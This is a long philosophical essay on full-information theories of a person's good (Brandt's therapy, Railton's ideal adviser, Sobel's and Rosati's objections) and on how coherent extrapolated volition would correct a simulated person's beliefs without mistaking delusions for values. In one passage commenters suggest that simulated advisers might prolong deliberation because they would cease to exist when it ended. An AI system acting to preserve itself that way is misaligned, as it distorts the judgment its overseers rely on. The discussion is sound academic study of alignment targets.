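# Telling a person's considered values from their delusions when an AI simulates them

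## What it means to correct a simulated person's beliefs

Several proposals for making artificial intelligence serve human wishes would have an AI find out what a person really wants by simulating that person, giving the simulation better information than the person has, and seeing what it chooses. The idea has roots in full-information accounts in moral philosophy, which hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Its best-known form in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for a very powerful system to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Any such scheme has to change what the simulated person believes. Many of our values depend on our beliefs, so it matters a good deal which beliefs are changed and who changes them.

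*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a small example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A bystander who knows this and wants to help could advise Fred to change his request, show him what is in both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. But the bystander can't comfortably hand over box A and consider Fred helped.

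Fred's decision to ask for box A combines a belief, that box A holds the diamond, with a value, that he wants the diamond. Decision theorists write this combination as EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), where the worth of an option a is the value u of what it yields in each possible state of the world s, weighted by the probability p that the person gives to that state and summed over all states. Suppose Fred gives box A a 90% chance of holding the diamond, and a diamond is worth 1 to him and an empty box 0. Box A is then worth 0.9 and box B 0.1. If the probability for box A is changed to zero, box A is worth 0 and box B 1, though Fred likes diamonds exactly as much as before. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same distinction between beliefs and "tastes", and warns that an AI that shares a person's tastes may still decide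 differently from them if it holds different beliefs about the world.

Yudkowsky describes the problem with box A in four ways. Fred would be disappointed on opening it. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that this was box A. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. All four suggest that correcting the belief serves Fred, which is why the case looks so easy.

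Similar cases occur in ordinary software work. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes one in which a programmer sees an error message about a missing module, has lost track of which software environment is active, and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. Reinstalling it would fulfill the request but would not fix the error.

### Simulating a person instead of asking

A simulation of a person, as the term is used here, is any model that someone uses to work out what that person would think or choose. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade, so you bring that because you imagine your friend would want it if they could see what you see. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a language model uses records of one evaluator's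 past judgments to predict which of two new responses that evaluator would prefer, if either. The most detailed simulation would be a hypothetical copy of a brain. Yudkowsky proposes a model of an individual mind, as detailed as the job requires, that approximates what would happen if someone put new knowledge into your head, left you to think for a year, or watched your opinions over fifty years of growing up. He hopes to do this without creating a new person inside the computer, and admits that ruling this out might limit or bias the predictions.

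*PERSONAJUDGE* tries to reproduce a person as they are, while Yudkowsky's simulator also improves them. This is called idealisation, and it means changing a person before asking what they want, for example by giving them more facts and time and reducing their errors. Arbital lists knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better with some added self-control, but concedes that even a term like "know more" seems value-laden. The hope is that idealisation brings out a person's considered values, the things they would still care about after informed and careful reflection.

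If the choice is between two boxes on a table, there is no need to simulate Fred, because someone can open the boxes and let him look. He can check for himself, and he can object. Simulation becomes attractive when he can't look, or when asking him would give the wrong answer. Asked before he has looked, Fred says "box A". One could instead ask him what he would prefer if his belief turned out to be false. *Position* (2026) describes this as a real but partial improvement on taking people's feedback at face value, because their existing convictions can also influence their hypothetical answers.

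People are also imperfect reporters of what they want. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of the subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their choices as through written statements. Those who entrusted their decisions to the agent that used their statements believed, on average, that it did better than the agent that used their choices, but it did worse. This is a reason not to treat self-description as conclusive, but it doesn't justify altering anyone's beliefs in a simulation, since choices can also rest on false beliefs. A stronger reason to simulate is that some idealisations can't be carried out in the real world. For example, nobody can wait fifty years for Fred to grow wiser before answering him.

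### Three changes to the example

In the diamond case, the simulator corrects a belief by replacing something the simulated person believes with what the simulator takes to be true. Fred could also be asked what the code of a safe superhuman AI should look like. Yudkowsky describes him as a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, so he has no view on this question for the simulator to replace. The simulator has to supply the simulated Fred with new beliefs.

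Yudkowsky thinks that even a successful crash course would take years. Fred would need new skills and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. He would also come to reject much of what his people believe, so giving him knowledge would mean correcting many of his beliefs too. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, so "what Fred would want if he knew" would no longer have a single answer, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself. But today's Fred already has some values. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either of those is.

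Yudkowsky calls the gap "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the result, medium if he would need long education and argument first, and long if his present self would find the result incomprehensible. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred, not whether the teaching was fair.

In a variant of the box example, Fred refuses to consider that he might be wrong or to discuss what should happen if he is, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition here "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself. A simulator could still write "the diamond is in box B" into the model, and the simulated Fred would ask for box B. But no evidence would have convinced the real Fred of this, so the simulator has also changed how he forms beliefs. It is no longer obvious that the simulated Fred's choice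 reflects what Fred wants rather than what a more sensible person with the same tastes would want.

The case for correcting Fred is weaker if he isn't indignant. Suppose he opens box A, sees nothing, and announces that the diamond is invisible. He feels no disappointment and never wishes he had chosen differently, so two of Yudkowsky's four reasons no longer apply. The only remaining grounds for correcting him are that he wanted a diamond and doesn't have one.

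Stubbornness of this kind differs from disagreement. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", Yudkowsky thinks other people should accept his answer, because we predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky uses a genie to stand for a very powerful machine. He does not extend the rule to a genie that grants a dangerous wish because Fred has told it to stop explaining and follow orders.

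For the last change, suppose that Fred wants box A because he believes his grandfather's spirit lives in it and needs a guardian. Correcting this belief would remove his reason for wanting box A, and box B contains nothing he would like better. His wish may have come from loyalty to the old man or a need to be useful, which he could direct toward something real, but it may not have. Yudkowsky's own Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates no one. In the story, this wish grows stronger even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth, but only because Yudkowsky stipulated this comforting result.

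With actual people, it is less clear than with Fred that a value would survive the correction of a belief. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* quotes someone who stood awake in their room all night to resist the devil, concentrating on love and peace to send them out into the world. Without the belief in the devil, this person would have had no contest to win. Their concern for love and peace might have remained, but the account doesn't settle whether it would. Correction got Fred a diamond, but it can also do harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), a person who gives up a long-held belief that they are a famous broadcaster, and accepts that they have been mentally unwell, may develop low self-esteem, depression and suicidal thoughts.

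### Delusions, mistakes and shared convictions

The usual psychiatric definition of a delusion comes from the glossary of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. It defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly maintains despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The glossary excludes beliefs ordinarily accepted in the person's culture or subculture, such as articles of religious faith. A false belief that involves a value judgment counts as a delusion only if the judgment is "so extreme as to defy credibility". Even the clinical definition therefore requires somebody to decide when a value judgment is too extreme.

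A delusion differs from an ordinary mistake mainly in how it responds to evidence. The original Fred is merely mistaken, since he will change his mind as soon as he looks. The definition of *Delusion* in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, requires that contrary experience shift the belief only briefly or not at all. Introspection won't reveal the difference, because from the inside a delusion is "simply a belief" (*Understanding delusions*), and people hold many ordinary beliefs just as intensely.

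Falsehood is an imperfect test for delusion. The DSM's fifth edition, in its section on schizophrenia, drops the word "false" and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives one reason for caution: a person who finds proof of secret surveillance in every trivial event may, by coincidence, really be under surveillance. A simulator that looked only for false beliefs would miss this belief, however bad the person's reasons for it.

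Psychiatrists use a separate term, overvalued idea, for a rigid and preoccupying belief that others in the person's culture or subculture share. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* distinguishes it from delusion because it is shared. Under ICD-11's *MB26.08 Religious delusion* (2024), the classification depends on whether other members of the person's own religious group accept the belief as possible, so the same conviction could qualify as a delusion in one church but not in another.

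This exception makes sense for doctors because it keeps them from diagnosing someone just for having a strange religion. It is awkward for a simulator, because the number of people who share a belief is weak evidence that it is true. The psychologist Max Coltheart, whose objections the encyclopedia entry quotes, asks whether a belief held by a whole community couldn't still be delusional. A simulator that keeps the exception leaves the islanders' belief in celestial beings alone, but dropping it means correcting the beliefs of an entire culture.

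In the preprint *Should 'delusion' denote any fixed false belief*, Krakauer attributes most of the trouble with defining delusions to the assumption that they occur only in psychosis, though false, fixed beliefs plainly occur outside it. A broad definition suits simulation better because nobody is making a diagnosis. In this broad sense, a delusion is a false or unfounded belief that a person holds firmly despite strong contrary evidence. A "clinical delusion" is then one that is a symptom of a disorder.

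### Four questions for every case

Anyone can check a belief about what is in a box by looking inside. For harder matters, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI should at minimum not let the errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences grow over time, with error measured against "an appropriate evidential standard". For forecasts, one workable measure is the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability for its distance from what actually happened. No such score exists for beliefs about the grandfather's spirit, so whoever picks the standard does much to decide whether those beliefs count as errors.

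Correcting a person's false belief can change the values that rested on it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. In earlier work, the *Constructive Alignment* researchers found that correcting students' folk theories changed their preferences about education. Current tests of AI assistants tend to handle beliefs and values separately. Under the scoring rules of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an assistant loses seven points for not pointing out a user's factual error and, in another category, three points for subtly steering the user away from a stated value, for instance with unsolicited counterarguments. Telling the smoker that smoking is harmful could both correct an error and count as an unsolicited counterargument.

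Supplying knowledge becomes indoctrination when it instills beliefs in a way that bypasses or disables a person's ability to assess them. A simulated person may simply wake up with the new knowledge, without a real pupil's chance to interrupt the teacher or walk out. The Alignment Forum's *normative extrapolated volition* would admit only valid arguments to the process and exclude things that merely change a mind, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. It would distinguish the two by conditions that we ourselves would endorse. But the hunter-gatherer Fred has no opinion yet on what makes an argument about AI valid, so he would have to learn that from the course too.

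A person's values are reflectively stable if that person would keep them after examining them by his or her own standards, but this doesn't prove that the beliefs behind them are sound. Yudkowsky builds a version of reflective stability into his proposal, in which the extrapolation should consider only the desires that Fred would want it to consider. But the Fred with the invisible diamond may examine his convictions regularly and find nothing wrong with them, and so may a simulated Fred whose years of schooling were subtly slanted from the start.

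## The fully informed self: Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Philosophers asked what people would want if they were better informed long before anyone proposed simulating such people by computer. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) opens with three examples that show the appeal of this idea. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Someone no longer wants to see a man hanged after learning that he is the defense attorney and not the accused. A philosopher who wants to become a lifeguard loses interest after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the new information seems to improve the person's desires.

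These examples assume that the person believes the information and reacts to it sensibly. A full-information account also has to cover cases where they don't. The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed two of the best-known versions. Brandt puts the person through a kind of therapy and looks at which desires remain. Railton asks a fully informed version of the person for advice.

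### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is "good" with talk of what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", which he thought could be tested empirically. He took from existing therapies only the parts in which patients confront facts and logic. The name is misleading because, as Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt didn't mean any actual school of treatment.

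The procedure starts with something the person wants or dislikes for its own sake. Brandt tests for this by asking whether the person would still want or dislike it if they put its probable consequences out of mind. Suppose a woman's parents scolded her whenever she played, and as an adult she dislikes relaxation and jokes. She dislikes an idle afternoon even though she doesn't expect it to do her any harm.

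The next step is to choose the information. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt allows whatever the science of the person's day accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. The patient selects every item of this information that would affect particular desires. For the woman, this might include that her parents were unusual in punishing play and that nobody will scold her now.

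She must then represent these facts to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time, perhaps when a friend has invited her to a party. Brandt's definition sets no number of repetitions. He expects repetition to work because of how he thinks people acquire likes and dislikes. A child who is often punished while playing comes to dislike play, and the dislike spreads to things that resemble it. The dislike can weaken if the child keeps playing without being punished, and it can narrow if she reminds herself how the play on offer differs from the play that got her into trouble.

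Brandt calls the woman's dislike irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Otherwise he calls it rational, meaning only that it isn't irrational. He uses this test because we can criticise a belief for being false, but not a desire. We can only show that the desire would be different if evidence and logic had influenced it as much as possible. The woman's dislike is based on a connection that held in one household but doesn't hold everywhere, and it lasts only as long as she doesn't dwell on this.

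Brandt thus defines error by current science and public evidence. The science and evidence available on the islands where Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred lives might not correct anyone's belief in celestial beings. Loeb objects that limiting the relevant information to the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. Dropping the limit would avoid this problem, but then nobody could carry out the therapy, because nobody would have all the facts.

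### Informing and conditioning

Brandt tried to keep the therapy from turning into persuasion. He ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could introduce somebody else's values. Any process that supplies a simulated person with beliefs should exclude the same things, but Brandt's list does not rule out repetition.

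A smoker who already believes that smoking causes cancer learns nothing new by recalling it for the hundredth time. If his desire to smoke disappears only at the hundredth repetition, the repetition itself is part of the cause. In Brandt's defence, people often know a fact without thinking of it when it matters. Reminding the smoker as he reaches for a cigarette helps him use what he already knows, which is close enough to informing him. This defence covers repetition that makes up for inattention, but it is harder to apply to a smoker who has the fact fully in mind, still wants the cigarette, and stops wanting it only after another ninety repetitions.

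*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes the related point that, since people learn many of their desires by association, a person could conceivably weaken almost any desire by dwelling long enough on the differences between one thing and another. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. The book rejects this distinction because a claim about what would "actually" happen in a therapy nobody has undergone is still hypothetical. That seems too quick. What a treatment would do still differs from what it could conceivably do, just as there is a fact about whether a particular lump of sugar would dissolve in a cup of tea. But the answer depends on how long the treatment lasts, and Brandt gives no reason for choosing ten repetitions over ten thousand.

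Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), worries that picturing facts vividly can destroy sensible desires. Someone who vividly and repeatedly pictures what goes on in other people's digestive systems might no longer want to eat in company. Everything they picture is true, but we wouldn't conclude that their wish to have dinner with friends had been irrational. Brandt can't dismiss the facts about digestion as irrelevant, since for him a fact is relevant if it affects the desire. He could answer that the therapy must present the pleasures of the evening just as vividly. This would probably preserve the desire, but it requires some way of telling when two things are equally vivid.

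Velleman doubts that there is one right way to present a fact. A surgeon could accurately describe an operation in words, draw a diagram or show a film of it, and a patient might agree to the operation after one presentation and refuse it after another. Whoever chooses the presentation therefore influences the resulting desire. Brandt could instead call a desire irrational only if it would disappear under every accurate presentation. The verdicts would be safer, but many desires would be left without one.

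The therapy can also fail by having no effect. Brandt accepts that some desires firmly learned in early life may resist it, and that his definition makes them rational. Sennett thinks Brandt should have been more troubled by this. Suppose an alcoholic keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends, and no amount of reflection on these losses would remove his desire to drink. By Brandt's test, that desire is rational. Sennett also assumes that cognitive methods have no effect on a person with severe psychosis, and if so, all of that person's desires are rational by the same test.

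For delusions this is a serious flaw, because resistance to evidence is part of what makes a belief a delusion. Suppose a man won't eat at home because he believes that his neighbours are poisoning his food. He can vividly picture the laboratory report on his dinner every evening, but if he doesn't believe it, his aversion will survive and pass the test. Brandt might say that the man isn't truly aware of a fact he doesn't believe, but then something other than the therapy would have to make him believe it. Sennett suggests a third category. A desire would be irrational if the therapy alters it, rational if the therapy creates or strengthens it, and non-rational if the therapy leaves it alone. The man's aversion would then no longer count as rational, though he still wouldn't eat at home.

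### Railton's adviser

Asking what a person would want if informed has another problem. Suppose someone wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed counterpart already knows and does not want to look it up. If a thing is good for her only when her informed counterpart wants it, then looking up the time does her no good, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. An account commits it by explaining a fact about someone by what would be true of them under certain conditions, when bringing about those conditions would change that fact.

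Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how attempts to repair the theory lead to Railton's version. Leaving out some refinements, with A for the actual person and A+ for the fully informed one, the steps are:

1. Something is good for A if and only if A desires it.
2. Something is good for A if and only if A+ desires it.
3. Something is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want it.

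A person who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects is a counterexample to the first formula. Shemmer's counterexample to the second is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the day on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Under the third formula, which is Railton's, the mathematician can see that the labourer has no use for the problem, and the well-informed film-goer can still advise her counterpart to look up the time.

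In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) turns a person, A, into an idealized version, A+, by giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's own body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the laws that govern them. A+ also reasons without error about how to achieve given ends. A+ then considers what he would want to want if he were in A's actual condition.

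Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, can see that Lonnie is not only homesick but also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and often can't be detected by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear liquids would soon help, and would even ease his homesickness a little. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them, but he might still want Lonnie to want them instead of milk, or at least to act as if he did.

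Most of the knowledge in this story has to be supplied, because Lonnie has no opinion about dehydration to correct. The case is still easy, for much the same reason as Fred and his diamond. Lonnie already wants to feel better, and the advice serves that wish. He can also check whether it works. Railton adds another traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear liquids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless.

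Lonnie comes to want the right drink even without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then notices a sign for 7-Up and buys a bottle because he knows the brand. He drinks several more that evening and wakes up much better. After more such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, possibly without ever understanding why. Railton thinks that people's wants often move toward their interests through this kind of trial and error, though he stresses that nothing guarantees it. Many people live a normal life without ever discovering some of their most basic interests. Trial and error works worst when the results of a mistake are slow or hard to trace, and an adviser would be most useful and hardest to check in those cases.

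For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluid good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's advice merely responds to those facts. Railton draws a comparison with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a decay event a probability of one fifth, but that judgment doesn't cause the atoms to have that probability. According to Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, what the adviser would want likewise depends on dispositions the actual person has.

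Railton admits that his account doesn't fully avoid the conditional fallacy. Giving a person full information may disturb the psychology we hoped to measure, and A+ may be unable to set aside his own current desires when he imagines being A. Railton replies that any measurement of preferences has this problem, since merely reflecting on what we want can change it. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for the disturbance, but doesn't supply one.

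Shemmer asks by what standard the adviser should choose. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that desire reflects John's goals, not the neighbour's good. Similarly, someone's informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, but we would not conclude that hard work is good for the actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account was meant to define that good. Railton's wording suggests a reply. The adviser imagines himself in A's place, so ordinary self-interest could replace benevolence. But it matters whether he keeps his own goals when he imagines this.

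Shemmer illustrates this difficulty with an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, although the actual self would find this unreasonable. To protect the actual person's autonomy, Shemmer proposes a minimal requirement that the adviser give only advice this person could in principle reasonably accept. The person need not understand the justification, but someone he reasonably trusts must be able to. This would stop the convert from imposing his new faith, and is a useful safeguard against indoctrination. It doesn't fully settle what to do about a man with a delusion, who may trust nobody who disagrees with him.

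### Comparing lives that don't fit into one head

Railton offers a way of thinking about how A turns into A+. We often know how one new belief would change someone's desires. Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change in belief can consist of many such small ones, so we might follow the changes one at a time all the way to A+. This works only if the order in which the beliefs arrive makes no difference, and Railton calls that "a big 'if'". In 1994, Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued in effect that for whole lives the order does make a difference. His argument has three premises:

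1. To rank the lives open to a person, an adviser must know what each would be like for the person living it.
2. For some lives, nobody can know this without living them.
3. Living one life can make it impossible to experience another as the person living it would.

Suppose one life is that of a fisherman who never leaves his island and has never heard of any other place. By the second premise, an adviser may have to live this life, because reading about it may not be enough. If he lives it after a career as a surgeon in a large city, he will remember the surgery. If those memories affect his days on the island, his life there differs from the fisherman's, so to live exactly the fisherman's life he would have to live it without them.

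Sobel therefore considers an adviser who gets amnesia after each life and recovers all the memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering the fisherman's life alongside a hundred others may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could still misjudge what it was worth to the fisherman. He also objects that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require the adviser to be sane, but then he may not be enough like the original person to speak for them.

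Sobel also objects that a person has more than one informed self. The informed version of someone at twenty may disagree with the informed version of the same person at sixty, and any rule for choosing or combining them needs its own defence. Finally, he objects that an adviser used to a perfect existence might pity his actual self, as we would pity ourselves after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that that self would be better off dead. The actual life might still be well worth living, and look terrible only in comparison with the adviser's own.

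Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also attacks the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" over all one's possible lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the difficulty by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of character. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone choosing between being attentive to other people's feelings and being stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that he had no character of his own left with which to prefer either. Norlin isn't convinced that this proves such an adviser impossible, and thinks Rosati shows only that imagining one leads to vexing problems.

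The second of Sobel's three premises is the easiest to dispute. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, argued that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it, and doubted that knowing what something is like adds much to its evaluation. This is plausible for some choices, since a person can know without trying both that a life of chronic pain is worse than the same life without it. It is less plausible for the fisherman, whose life may be valuable because of things that sound dull when described. Another reply is to demand less of the adviser. Stephen Campbell, in a master's thesis of the same year, accepted that the adviser's rankings would be imprecise, and observed that we can't compare ice cream flavours perfectly either. Railton had already allowed that A+ might find several options equally good, which in his view makes a person's good "pluralistic" without undermining the theory.

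Loeb's worry is more practical. A human would need several lifetimes to learn all this, and their conclusions about what is good might keep changing as they learned more. Idealising the learner's mind would avoid the delay, but it would also make the learner less like a human, and human psychology is our only basis for predicting what they would want. A materialist can answer that an idealised learner is still possible, because the laws of psychology only describe brains as they happen to be, and physics permits other kinds. But there would be many ways to build such a learner, and learners built differently might give different advice.

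Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint that idealisation removes the limitations that let people value things as they do. If Sobel is right, more information isn't always an improvement. Murphy notes that a theory requiring less information might escape these criticisms altogether.

### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Rosati's other argument would apply even to an adviser who could manage all the comparisons. She assumes that what is good for a person must connect with something that person cares about, at least when they are calm and have the information ordinarily available. But full information may require emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults and failures. To understand the discomfort this causes, her adviser must be able to feel for the friends, and may come to care about sparing them. If the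 woman lacks that empathy, she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to order the pie.

She could also say that the informed person isn't really her. Murphy likens this to an objection to John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree on if they knew nothing about their own place in society. Critics doubted that decisions by imaginary people could bind real ones. According to Shemmer, Rosati doesn't insist that the adviser be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser can have authority if their standpoint answers the concerns that made the person seek advice. But the changes needed to inform the adviser fully may be so extensive that they give the adviser traits the person would have good reason to find repugnant.

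Rosati also thinks that full-information accounts leave no proper room for questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify us with our present motives. Many people have ideals that conflict with those motives. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser can appeal to that wish. This helps if she has the wish, but the argument from empathy was about someone who may not have it.

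Railton can point out that people do take such advice seriously. Suppose you want something but suspect that you are missing some facts. If you learned that you would reject it once you had them all, your doubts would normally grow, even if the desire remained. Norlin thinks that whether people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question. He also thinks that redefining "full information" as everything a person is capable of knowing could avoid the problem, because the adviser would then be easier to recognise as oneself.

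This redefinition creates a problem for anyone hoping to correct delusions. The man who believes his food is poisoned may be unable to learn that it isn't. If so, an adviser limited to what he can know would share his fear and tell him not to eat. An adviser who knew the truth would give better advice, but it is less obvious why that adviser should have authority over him. This tension hardly shows in Lonnie's case, because he would readily believe a doctor.

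### Why improve the person at all?

Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for that person. David Enoch asked in 2005 why they should idealise anyone. We want a watch to have fresh batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. If the position of the hands determined the time, a flat battery would be no fault. Most subjectivists think that attitudes are like this second kind of watch, and that what is good for us depends on how we respond. So they can't say that informed responses are better because they are more accurate.

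Railton has his own answer, because he doesn't think the adviser's wants make anything good. He thinks the facts about Lonnie do. Lonnie-Plus is then like an ordinary watch, which shows the time but doesn't set it, and there is every reason to keep him in good repair. But we need Lonnie-Plus to tell us which of the countless facts about Lonnie matter. If his reactions determine this, then what is good for Lonnie depends on those reactions after all.

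Other subjectivists can say that information connects an attitude with its real object. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. She wants a happy marriage, which is not available. Correcting her belief shows how she feels about the marriage she can have. The same goes for Fred, who wants a box with a diamond in it.

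This seems to be the best reply to Enoch, but it justifies less than either Brandt or Railton wants. It supports correcting a person's beliefs about the thing they desire, but not making them cleverer, more imaginative or more empathetic, except where they need these qualities to understand what they would be getting. It also doesn't settle what someone wants when the thing they desire turns out not to be there, as when Fred learns that his grandfather's spirit isn't in the box. What he would want then might depend on how someone told him.

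### From a definition to an estimate

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked which of Sobel's objections threaten Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, in which a machine tries to work out what a person values. They thought it faces all four of the problems above (the many voices, the two faults of the amnesia procedure and the pitying adviser). But they also distinguished it from ideal-adviser theories in a way that weakens the objections. Those theories usually try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so a single wrong verdict counts against them. Extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what a person values, and a method may be useful even if it is approximate.

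To show what this allows, they described a parliament inspired by a proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of one person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote on choices and trade with one another. The versions no longer have to agree, because voting and trading combine their views. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia or goes mad from recovering the memories of many lives.

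Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged several weaknesses in the parliament. No member has lived all the lives being compared, so members may misjudge one another's lives. If most of the possible paths would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with insane people. Detailed simulations might also have moral claims of their own. And the parliament does little to prevent pity, since its members might all have improved so much that they look down on the actual person.

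Yudkowsky replied that pity looks like a known quirk of human judgment: people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100 and the actual person's is worth 10, on a scale where anything above 0 is better than death. The actual person's life is worth living, but an adviser who imagines falling from 100 to 10 and counts the loss double arrives at minus 180. Yudkowsky would have the machine convert such reactions into judgments about outcomes and give the adviser an accurate model of how the actual person experiences things. The adviser would then see that modest improvements would bring this person great joy. Another participant remarked that an adviser who found the actual person's life so poor should recommend raising that person to the adviser's level rather than recommending death.

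Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that someone who has lived a life is the best judge of it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want a machine to take the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He thought the machine should model how his present values judge such a future, without simply adopting the feelings he would have in it. This is sensible for heroin, but a strict version would also discount the pleasure that Shemmer's labourer would take in mathematics if he learned it.

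Yudkowsky illustrated the machine's task with a person who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. An accurate model of the person predicts that they will drink it. To find out what they want, the machine would separate their basic values from their factual beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own, and run the decision again. The simulated person then asks for water. Yudkowsky conceded that a realistic model of human decisions would be very messy, and that a single division between beliefs and values might not be enough. The division is clear in the bleach example but less clear for the man who fears his neighbours, because his fear may have been there before he had any beliefs about poison.

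Some commenters thought Sobel's worries depended on human limitations, since an artificial adviser need not get bored, go mad or forget anything. Others thought the parliament had human failings too. Its members might prolong the debate because they would stop existing when it ended, or each might argue for the life that would make the actual person most like themselves. Another reply was that a definition may be vague where its subject is vague. A good definition of baldness need not classify every head, and two very different lives may have no exact ranking.

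An approximate answer is good enough for many purposes. A machine that correctly advises Lonnie against the milk doesn't need to rank the lives of fishermen and surgeons. But an estimate needs a right answer to approximate, and Sobel and Rosati doubt that the fully informed person can provide one. Muehlhauser and Williamson said only that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. That treats the result as evidence, which a person could weigh against what else they know about themselves. A machine that acted directly on the result would give them no chance to do so.

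## Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

The machine in coherent extrapolated volition would act on the result of the extrapolation, even if that meant replacing itself with something humanity preferred. Yudkowsky called the procedure that estimates a person's volition the "dynamic". It takes a reading or model of Fred's mind, adds other things the machine knows, such as where the diamond is, and produces a statement of what Fred wants. Calling a program a dynamic doesn't guarantee that it estimates Fred's volition, since someone could give the name to a program that models a potted plant instead of Fred and interprets the waving of its leaves.

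The outcome therefore depends on how the dynamic changes Fred. Yudkowsky described these changes in one sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause.

### The clauses

The "knew more" clause covers corrections such as the one to Fred's guess about the diamond. Fred authorises that correction only in the sense that he wanted a diamond. The AI decides what is true, and in Arbital's version the simulated person knows everything the AI knows. This is reasonable where the AI has good evidence, but the clause gives Fred no way to dispute what the AI takes to be true.

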